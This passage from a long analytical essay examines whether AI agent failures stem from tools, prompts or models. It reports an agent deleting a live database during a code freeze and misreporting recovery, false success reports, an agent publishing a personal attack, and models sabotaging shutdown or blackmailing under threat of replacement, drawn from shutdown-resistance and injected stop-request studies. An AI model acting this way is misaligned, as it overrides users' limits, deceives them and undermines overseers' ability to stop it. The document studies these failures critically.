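Broken software may be one reason. Scheduled jobs and heartbeats often failed to run, and some agents, including Ash, had no working scheduled jobs for the first few days. A person often had to notice the failure and tell the agent to check its email. The researchers upgraded OpenClaw on February 10, partway through the study, which fixed the scheduled jobs.

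The upgrade changed the harness but kept the models, so it works as a rough before-and-after test. In the first version of their paper, the researchers write that even after the upgrade they saw no such initiative without explicit instructions. Faulty timers therefore can't be the whole explanation, but they could have had a lasting effect. If the agents had saved notes about failed jobs, these might have discouraged them from scheduling more. Starting new agents with blank memories on the repaired version would have tested this.

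The upgrade also limits what the other cases show about OpenClaw. Ash's reset and the tests with background scripts both took place before February 10, so newer versions might have produced different results.

The two models can't be fairly compared from these incidents, even though the mail reset and the endless scripts both involved Kimi K2.5. The four Kimi agents were on one Discord server and the two Claude agents were on another, with a different owner. They received different requests from different people, and each had its own tools and memory. Even agents with the same model could behave differently. Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and when Shapira asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied.

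A less direct comparison suggests that the harness mattered. When an agent could not finish setting up its own software, the researchers ran a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor on the same machine, and it was usually more successful. But the coding agents may have used different models, so this comparison doesn't separate the harness's effect from the model's either.

### The folder that Gemini CLI could not find

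In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, apparently lost his files because of a similar false assumption about the result of a command. He was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

Gemini correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was in. It proposed creating the new folder next to the old one and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, and then `move`. Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop. After several failed searches, Gemini wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," according to Slashdot.

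According to Gupta, whose explanation AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats, `mkdir` failed and Gemini didn't notice. Gemini then told Windows to move every file to the missing folder. Because the folder didn't exist, Windows treated its name as a new name for each file. If the original folder had held a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, Windows would have renamed a.txt to "anuraag_xyz project", then overwritten it with b.txt, and then overwritten that with c.txt, so only the last file would have survived.

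This account is widely repeated but not well established. A Hacker News discussion, reposted on frontpage, quotes Gupta's note that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line and wrote the analysis with the help of AI. One commenter observed that the overwriting should have left a single file with the folder's name, but the output showed no such file. Another wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to one file name and stops with an error. A third claimed that Windows would have created the missing folder. The last two claims conflict, but either behavior would have prevented the overwriting.

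According to Gupta's account, the files left the original folder and nobody found them. Running the same commands on a spare Windows computer, first directly and then through the July 2025 version of Gemini CLI, would show whether Windows or the harness made the files disappear. One commenter suspected the harness because the destination was outside the project folder.

Gemini said that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". Like the apology from Yue's email agent, this explanation came after the loss and can't establish its cause. Gemini could have quoted a clear error message if there had been one in its context, so the guess is weak evidence that the harness showed no error, though Gemini may have overlooked one.

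How much the model is to blame depends on whether it had an error to read. If the harness returned "Access is denied" and Gemini continued, the model ignored available evidence. If the harness returned nothing, the model made a risky assumption that better output would have corrected. In both cases, Gemini could have checked that the new folder existed before moving files into it.

The harness may have made even that check difficult. Gemini wrote that its security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside it. If this was accurate, Gemini could run a command that sent files to a place it could not inspect. A safer harness would either let the agent read the destination or block the move.

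Gupta said he was ready to pay for Claude instead. Several people in the discussion described their own losses. One said Claude Sonnet 4 had deleted an entire file when asked to remove a single function. These anecdotes can't show which product is safer.

### Replit's deleted database

That same month, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to make no changes. It then told him a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

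The loss was partly due to a flaw in Replit's product, which let the agent change the live database while it was still developing the app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would separate development databases from live ones, which would have prevented the loss whatever the model did.

The false statement about the rollback might also have come from missing information. If the harness didn't provide the information that Replit could restore databases, the model may have based its answer on how other systems work. It still presented a guess as a fact, and Lemkin could have given up on his data if he had believed it.

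Other statements are harder to blame on the tools. Lemkin reported that the agent had created records for thousands of people who didn't exist, although he had repeatedly told it not to invent data. A failed command might explain an empty table, but not one full of fictional people. The agent could have done this partly because his instructions were no longer in its context, and his public posts don't establish what the context contained. But even without those instructions, the agent should not have presented invented records as real.

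### How to measure false reports of success

These incidents all lack a count of the times when a tool failed and the agent reported it honestly. An honest report rarely becomes news. The quantity of interest is

$$F = P(\text{agent reports success} \mid \text{task failed})$$

and an experimenter could measure it by making tools fail on purpose. What the tool returns would have to vary, because the same false "done" has different causes under different conditions:

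| What the model receives | What a false "done" would suggest |
|---|---|
| A clear error message | The model overlooked the error or misreported it |
| No output | The model assumed success, and the tool gave it too little information |
| A false message of success | The tool misled the model |
| A true message about a smaller job than the user requested | The model overstated the result |

Ash's reset belongs in the last row. Gupta's case belongs in one of the first two rows if his explanation is right, but we would need the exact text that Gemini received to tell which one. The invented records in Lemkin's database fit none of the rows, so an experiment on tool failures would miss that kind of falsehood.

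The experimenter should also vary whether the agent can check the result, for example by listing a folder's contents. An agent that repeats a false success message has less excuse if one more command would have shown that the message was false. Each combination would need many runs with several models in the same harness.

The right fix would depend on the results. If false reports mostly followed empty output, developers could have the harness return every command's exit code (normally zero only if the command succeeded) and list the destination folder after each move. If false reports were just as common after clear error messages, better output would not help much, and the model's developer would have to train the model to report failures.

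## Instructions and persona files as the cause: hostile posts and resisted shutdowns

An agent with working tools and an accurate memory can still misbehave because of how someone worded its instructions. A company has good reason to prefer this explanation, since it can delete a line from a prompt within hours, while retraining a model takes much longer. Three public disputes centered on wording, over hateful posts by the chatbot Grok, an OpenClaw agent's attack on a software maintainer, and models that resisted shutdown.

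### The instructions that xAI blamed

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot that answers users on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI apologized and blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which had brought retired instructions back into the system. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and said it was publishing the new system prompt on GitHub.

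Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which meant writing something hateful when the post was hateful. A third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" for the sake of an engaging reply.

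xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports. It said it had found the responsible lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behavior changes. But it gave no figures for how often Grok wrote hateful replies with and without each line.

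Outsiders could check only part of this account. xAI was already publishing some of Grok's instructions, and *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend the company added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line was public, but nobody outside xAI could see the retired instructions before the company quoted them, or confirm when they had returned. The two sets of instructions encourage similar behavior, so the posts may have required both.

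Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave a somewhat different explanation on July 9, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Excessive compliance could come from the instruction to match a user's tone or from training. Czopek concludes that training likely played a role alongside the instructions and the material Grok draws on.

If these instructions were "deprecated", an earlier version of Grok had presumably run with them. If that version didn't praise Hitler, something else must have changed too, such as the model, the other instructions or the posts it was answering.

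### What removing lines can show

Let $r(M, P)$ be the rate at which model $M$ misbehaves with prompt $P$. Ablation measures the effect of a single line $\ell$:

$$\Delta_\ell(M) = r(M, P) - r(M, P \setminus \{\ell\})$$

A large difference in behavior with and without the line shows that the line was a cause for this model and this prompt, but it doesn't rule out the model's training as another cause. If several competing models received Grok's instructions and the same posts, and matched the users' tone without becoming antisemitic, Grok's training would be a cause too. xAI's ablations didn't vary the model, so they couldn't test this.

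Removing one line at a time can also miss a cause. If "not afraid to offend" and the instruction to match a post's tone were each enough to produce hateful replies, removing only one of them would not stop the replies. Three suspect lines give only eight possible prompts, so xAI could easily have tested every combination.

Outsiders could have run a rough version of this test by adding the quoted lines to prompts for Grok and other models. A null result would have been hard to interpret, though, because Grok on X may have received other text that xAI did not publish.

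### A rejected code change

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Willison recounts that it was responding to an issue labeled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that he had prepared this issue as practice for beginners. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

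The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders to check GitHub, and blog often. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

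The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. After other people criticized the agent, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional". One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials around it suggest that they left out a "not".

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the persona file that OpenClaw loads into every prompt. OpenClaw's default version includes "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The second sentence of Rathbun's file was "You're important", followed by "Your a scientific programming God!" The file also included "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", "Call things out" and "Champion Free Speech".

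But the file also contained "Charm over cruelty". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it had "Don't be an asshole" and allowed everything else except leaking private information. An agent that followed the file closely could have objected to the rejection without attacking Shambaugh personally. The file made a combative reply more likely, but the model still had to favor some of the file's lines over others.

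### Human, persona file or model

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

The timing suggests that an agent wrote the posts. The code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. The operator's own post has spelling mistakes and a different style, and it uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones.

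This evidence doesn't rule out a short order from the operator, such as "write a post about how unfair this is", because the agent would have produced the same text at the same speed. The operator could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and the public record covers only the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh counts the apology and the absence of further attacks as evidence that the operator was not a troll. But the operator is anonymous, waited several days to come forward and has an obvious reason to play down their part.

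If the operator gave no order, the persona file is the leading explanation, but it isn't clear who wrote it. Spelling mistakes in some lines suggest that a human wrote them. Other lines look machine-written, and the operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file. OpenClaw's default persona file includes text inviting the agent to update it. Rathbun had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there. If the model added the combative lines itself, its earlier outputs shaped its later ones through the file, much as they did through the notes in the AI Village.

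The agent published a description of its configuration. The persona file in it matches the operator's copy but lacks the last several lines, which probably include the invitation to edit the file. The match only weakly confirms the operator's copy, because the operator could post to the agent's blog.

The third explanation, that the model escalated on its own, is the hardest to assess because nobody has said which model wrote the post. The operator rotated between models from several companies, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. One company's model could therefore have written a line in SOUL.md that another company's model later acted on.

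Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh argued that the model's willingness to write the hostile post mattered even if a human had prompted it, since the website versions of ChatGPT and Claude would refuse. A reader objected that nobody would need to ask for a hit piece, because asking for an emotional argument against discrimination might get the same result without triggering a refusal.

### The missing re-run

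The persona file is public and short, so it suits a controlled re-run, but nobody appears to have published one. An experimenter could build a copy of the repository in which a scripted maintainer rejects the agent's code for the reason Shambaugh gave, and give the agent a blog but no human to consult. The experimenter would then test several models with each of three persona files: OpenClaw's default, Rathbun's, and Rathbun's without the lines about being a god and not standing down.

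If attacks occurred only with Rathbun's full file, the removed lines would be a cause. If one model attacked even with the default file, that model's tendency to escalate would deserve more attention. The operator says they sometimes sent short nudges such as "respond how you want", and adding one would test how little human direction was needed.

The experiment would need many runs because such attacks may be rare. It also couldn't fully recreate the original context, which included the agent's earlier blog posts and whatever it had saved from Moltbook.

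Whatever the answer, the operator had left all publishing decisions to the agent. If the harness had held each post until the operator approved it, it would at least have been clear who was responsible.

### Models that would not shut down

The dispute over shutdown has much better evidence, because several groups changed the wording of the instructions and counted the results. For *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models a set of simple math problems and notified each model partway through that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

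The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that these instructions conflicted, since a model that shuts down can't finish its problems. Palisade tried clearer versions, and OpenAI's models resisted less but often didn't stop. Codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

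### Saying which instruction comes first

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested the same explanation in a similar environment. Both work on interpretability at Google DeepMind. They began with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran about 1,000 episodes for each version of the instructions:

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
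| Solve the problems, and comply if a shutdown notice comes | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown taking precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Solve the problems, then shut down afterward | 100% |

The two clarified versions also brought o3 and o4-mini to 100% compliance with shutdown, in 500 episodes each. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true rate of resistance is very likely below 0.3%.

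These rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's because Palisade counted only successful sabotage as a failure, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than immediate compliance, even a brief look around before shutting down. This difference probably explains why Gemini complied in all of Palisade's tests with an allow-shutdown instruction but in only 84% of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's.

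Gemini's written reasoning supported their explanation. When it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or save its progress. In 89% of these failures, its reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. The math was so easy and the notice so dramatic that it might have been reasonable to suspect a trick.

The researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behavior better than a survival drive does. The last row of the table supports this conclusion, because the models did not resist shutdown once their work was finished. But the clarified message both gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. The researchers added the explanation because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, taking that to be the right response. Some of the remaining failures may have come from confusion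 about the procedure rather than about priorities.

### Palisade's answer

Palisade's researchers extended their tests to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, led by Jeremy Schlatter. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarizes the results. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction in the user's message reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 needed much stronger wording:

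| Instruction to Grok 4 | Resisted shutdown |
|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% |
| This takes priority "over literally any other instruction" | 2% |

Ambiguity does not easily explain the middle row. The instruction addressed the conflict directly, and Grok 4 still resisted in two-thirds of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the prompts they had written. They took this as further evidence that models are sensitive to wording, and it is equally evidence that an instruction most people would find clear may not be clear enough for a model.

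OpenAI's models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt. This was unexpected because OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users'. If the models had only been unsure which instruction ranked higher, the move should have reduced resistance. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt AI agents, reports that some models resisted in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. It concludes that a model weighs even a firm instruction as only one consideration among others.

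Thorstad considers the results for twelve of the thirteen models closer to evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. The tests used one kind of task, in which nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the resistance that continued after models were told to allow shutdown came from the other model, Grok 4.

Neither side needs a survival drive to explain the results. Palisade's researchers tested for one by adding that the model "will never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model they tested, but they thought the models had probably recognized the situation as fictional. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that even the threat of replacement had no effect when priorities were clear. A reader of Palisade's report described the task as a way to earn points and awarded the points for shutting down once the notice came. Adding the line about never running again then made little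 difference. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* (December 2025) describes models that "go hard" at tasks, which fits a drive to finish the work.

### Later tests

*Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication by BlueDot, supported both sides. It used Palisade's code with o4-mini and found resistance in 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instruction and in none with prompts modeled on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. In robot tests that Palisade Research reported in February 2026, explicit instructions again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

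Two larger studies used tasks other than the math problems. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, consider the earlier shutdown tests confounded by ambiguous wording, so they varied the wording. Each of their seven office-like tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. Ten models completed 1,680 runs, 86 of which (5.1%) included the shortcut or a similar act.

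When the policy clearly prohibited the shortcut and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. Making the policy vague while leaving the official route open raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points. Blocking the official route while keeping the clear prohibition raised it by 15.7 points, to 37 of 210 runs. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference.

The models also differed greatly under identical instructions. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a follow-up on three tasks with the official route blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way in the harness to report that they were stuck reduced this to 4 of 18, though the sample was small.

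Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and checked whether seven newer models stopped or kept working. This is a milder failure than sabotage. In the main experiment, the agents could verify that a request came from their trusted operator. The researchers had also run the same requests as plain text with no way to check the source. These are the rates at which four of the models failed to stop on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

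| Model | Source can be verified | No way to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |

A model that ignores an unverified stop request isn't necessarily resisting its operator, because the request could be an attack. In tests with fake stop requests hidden in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one. Obeying every stop request makes a model easier to control but also lets attackers sabotage its work. The verification system came with other new text, including a list of permitted responses to a stop request, so verification alone may not explain the improvement.

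The reason given for stopping also strongly affected how often models ignored the request. Without verification, models on Terminal-Bench ignored 3.1% of requests that cited a human overseer and 31.1% of those that cited a nearly exhausted token budget, though both kinds told the agent to terminate immediately. Kimi K3 treated one budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

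In 61% of the cases where an agent failed to stop in sessions from real developers, it had already checked and learned that the request was genuine. The most common stated reason in those sessions was that the task took priority.

### What a one-sentence fix leaves open

Palisade's results for two models show why both sides of the dispute can be right. The 79% and the 2% come from different versions of the test, so the table is only a rough comparison:

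| | No instruction to allow shutdown | Instruction to allow shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79% resisted | 2% resisted |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0% resisted | 0% resisted |

In the first row, the sentence had a very large effect on o3, so its absence was a cause of the resistance. In the first column, the models received the same ambiguous instructions and only one resisted, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. The models themselves differed in what they did when the instructions were unclear, with o3 putting the task first and Claude 4 Opus putting the shutdown first.

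Readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post disagreed about its importance. A critic wrote that current models give a lot of weight to explicit instructions, so a developer can probably suppress any single unwanted behavior by naming it. Suppressing a behavior this way shows only that the instruction outweighed the model's reasoning toward it, not that the model never reasoned that way. An instruction to permit shutdown also wouldn't prevent other harmful shortcuts that nobody had thought to mention.

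One of the researchers replied that a model pursuing the goal in its prompt differs in an important way from a model with a goal of its own. The first kind is much easier to manage if it obeys an operator's written instruction that shutdown always takes precedence. The critic was not reassured, because a model that works out again in each session that shutdown would interfere with its goal is dangerous in much the same way.

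Their disagreement depends partly on how general the sentence can be. The critic doubted that the instruction "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user" would have stopped the resistance. The researcher agreed, saying the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation.

*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* offers some evidence on this from different experiments, run by Anthropic, in which models threatened with replacement blackmailed a fictional executive. Five newer models received several versions of the prompt. Warnings not to harm people did little to reduce misbehavior. A ranked list of goals reduced it more, especially in its most specific form. The strictest version included lines written to counter the excuses in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 didn't misbehave under any version, including the original, although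 Claude usually recognized that it was being tested.

If a model behaves well only when its instructions include a specific sentence, the operator has to foresee the conflict, and compaction can still remove the sentence from the context. The rate of misbehavior under imperfect instructions is therefore worth measuring even when better instructions bring it to zero.

A useful measure would average over the prompts that operators actually write:

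$$D(M) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[\,r(M, P)\,]$$

The result depends heavily on which prompts go into the average. It will exaggerate the tendency to resist if researchers chose prompts because they produce resistance, and hide it if they refined the prompts until the resistance disappeared. Palisade acknowledges that most behavioral tests show only that a behavior is possible.

The recorded developer sessions in *ShutdownMod* come closest to a sample of ordinary use, though the researchers wrote the stop requests. When verification was available, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 6.1% of those tests, Kimi K3 in 1.8% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.7%. The other four models always stopped. Qwen did worst with the plainest request, "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task", failing to stop 18.2% of the time.

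## Faults in Claude Code that users took for a worse model

In March 2026 users of Claude Code began complaining that it had become less intelligent, and some suspected that Anthropic was secretly rationing the model's computing power. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company could inspect its own code, prompts and servers, and it gave more detail than xAI had given about Grok:

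| Change | In effect | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Higher default restored |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Bug fixed in version 2.1.101 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Limits removed in version 2.1.116 |

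The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not programs that called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

### Less reasoning by default

Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and an effort setting influences how much they write. Claude Code sends this setting to the API with each request. In February the default for Opus 4.6 was high, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

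According to Anthropic, its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged this a good trade. A small average loss can include a larger loss on the hardest tasks, which may be why heavy users objected. Claude Code announced the change in a dialog and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the decision because of users' complaints, not a new test.

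### An agent that lost its reasons

The second fault made the agent forgetful. Normally the conversation history includes the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also temporarily cache recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After a long break the cached copy is gone, so the servers must process the whole conversation again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour.

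Because of a bug, the clearing continued on every later turn. Each request told the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost its reasoning from the current job too.

An agent might upgrade a library, conclude that the new version is incompatible with the login page, and restore the old one. Without its reasoning, it would see both edits but not why it made them, and it might try the upgrade again. This removes less than compaction, which can also remove the edits from the context. The missing reasoning accounts for the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported. Anthropic believes the fault also caused some users to reach their usage limits sooner, since changing the history on every turn kept the servers from reusing the cache.

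The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff did not catch it while using the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle and then resumed, so a tester who started a new session would not have seen it. Two unrelated changes also hid it. One was an internal experiment with message queues, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

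Anthropic considered resumed sessions a corner case. In the Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a user described starting a job, leaving for coffee or another project, and often returning more than an hour later. If many people work this way, the tests missed an ordinary use of the product.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 missed it. This result helps explain how the bug got through review, but it doesn't show how much the bug harmed anyone's work.

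### The 25-word limit

Anthropic found Opus 4.7 wordy and added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final answers to 100 words. It saw no harm in several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

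Anthropic doesn't explain how shorter messages led to worse code. It says that wordiness makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems, so the model may have been using the text between tool calls to reason through them.

This is the only one of the three changes for which Anthropic published a measured effect. The 3% drop could be due to chance if the company ran many evaluations, though a drop in both models makes that less likely. Anthropic also says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, which the company doesn't list.

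If an agent normally completes 60% of its tasks, reliably detecting a fall to 57% takes roughly 4,200 independent runs with each prompt. An individual user could not have detected a drop that small from a few afternoons of bad results.

### Why it looked like one decline

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days. The lower default affected users who hadn't chosen a setting, and the bug affected those who resumed idle sessions, so two colleagues using the same model on the same day could have had very different experiences. The length limits came after both problems had ended. Together, users' reports looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

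Anthropic introduced the length limits on the day it released Opus 4.7. A user who switched models that day also got a new prompt, so either change could have caused a worse result. Anthropic separated the two effects by removing the prompt line while keeping the model fixed.

### What one user's logs had shown

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, was the most detailed outside evidence before Anthropic's explanation. Claude wrote the analysis from one user's logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes an audit with the same figures to Stella Laurenzo.

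The logs show how many files the agent read for each edit it made:

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files it had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

InfoQ finds that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit much less well. Most of the fall came in February, before the first of the three changes, and the data end on April 1, before the length limits existed. The discarded reasoning could have affected only the last week of the data.

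Something else must explain the February decline. In early March, the user went from running a few sessions at a time to as many as ten or more across many projects, but this could have affected only the later figures. The baseline is also small, with only about 1,160 edits ($72 / 0.062$) compared with more than 14,000 in each later period, and most of the January logs were lost.

The software and the model both changed in February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, pointed to adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason and became the default on February 9 with the release of Opus 4.6. He also named the medium effort setting, but that came too late to explain a drop in February. The person who did the analysis replied that reasoning had stayed shallow for a month even with maximum effort and adaptive thinking turned off.

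The analysis blamed a feature that hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny answered that the feature changed only the display, and that Claude might have mistaken missing text in the saved files for missing reasoning. To avoid this problem, the analysis had estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block. Those estimates had fallen by 67% in late February, before the hiding began, so the hiding can't have caused that part of the drop.

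In a later exchange, Cherny read five transcripts from a user who had complained. Anthropic's records showed high effort on every request, so the lower default effort setting could not explain the errors in these sessions. The agent had produced no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number and a list of packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Rerunning the bad turns with adaptive thinking turned off would test whether the missing reasoning caused the errors.

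Anthropic's April report doesn't mention adaptive thinking. The problem with that mode isn't clearly the harness's fault, because the product turns it on but the model decides that a question needs no thought. Willison (2026), writing about the report, concludes that the models themselves were not to blame. That is right for the three changes the report lists, but may not be for every complaint.

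Two other measurements add little. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. The team tracked defects, security issues and task completion rates, but the article doesn't explain how the team combined them into one figure. The article also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks, almost the same as the 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

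### The server faults of 2025

Users had suspected a deliberate change before, when Claude's answers got worse for some people in August and early September 2025. Anthropic eventually found three faults in the systems that run its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes requests going to the wrong servers, answers containing strange characters or broken code, and a system that too often selected worse responses. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, identifies the third fault as a bug in an approximate method for finding the most likely next tokens on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

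The first fault sent some short conversations to servers set up for contexts of a million tokens. A routine change on August 29 made this more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted, according to an unofficial summary, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Routing was also "sticky", meaning later requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could get bad answers for hours while a colleague noticed nothing.

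Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's denial: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

The fault this time was in the servers, not in the model's weights or the harness. A second harness would have sent requests to the same faulty servers, so trying one would have wrongly suggested that the model was at fault. Trying another host would have been more useful, since misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

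### What critics said

Nolan reports that Anthropic's early replies in 2026 implied that users were largely to blame for the problems. Some users felt "gaslit", and many still suspected a shortage of computing power had really caused the changes. Anthropic told Nolan that computing power was a constraint across the industry, but that the faults had specific technical causes.

Anthropic's account partly fits the suspicion about motives. The company never says it changed the weights, but it did choose to make the model reason less, and clearing old reasoning was meant to save users money. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that better code review wouldn't have stopped deliberate decisions. Another asked why the extra quality checks promised after the 2025 faults hadn't caught the new ones. Checks on the servers wouldn't have been enough, because two of the changes depended on what Claude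 Code put in its requests and the third appeared only after an idle hour.

InfoQ also reports two complaints from Reddit. One is that Claude Code sometimes hands part of a job to Haiku, a cheaper model, and users can see this only in detailed logs. The other came from a user who claimed that instructions to be brief remained after the fix and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ takes the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five failures, so its success can't be credited to countering the brevity instructions alone.

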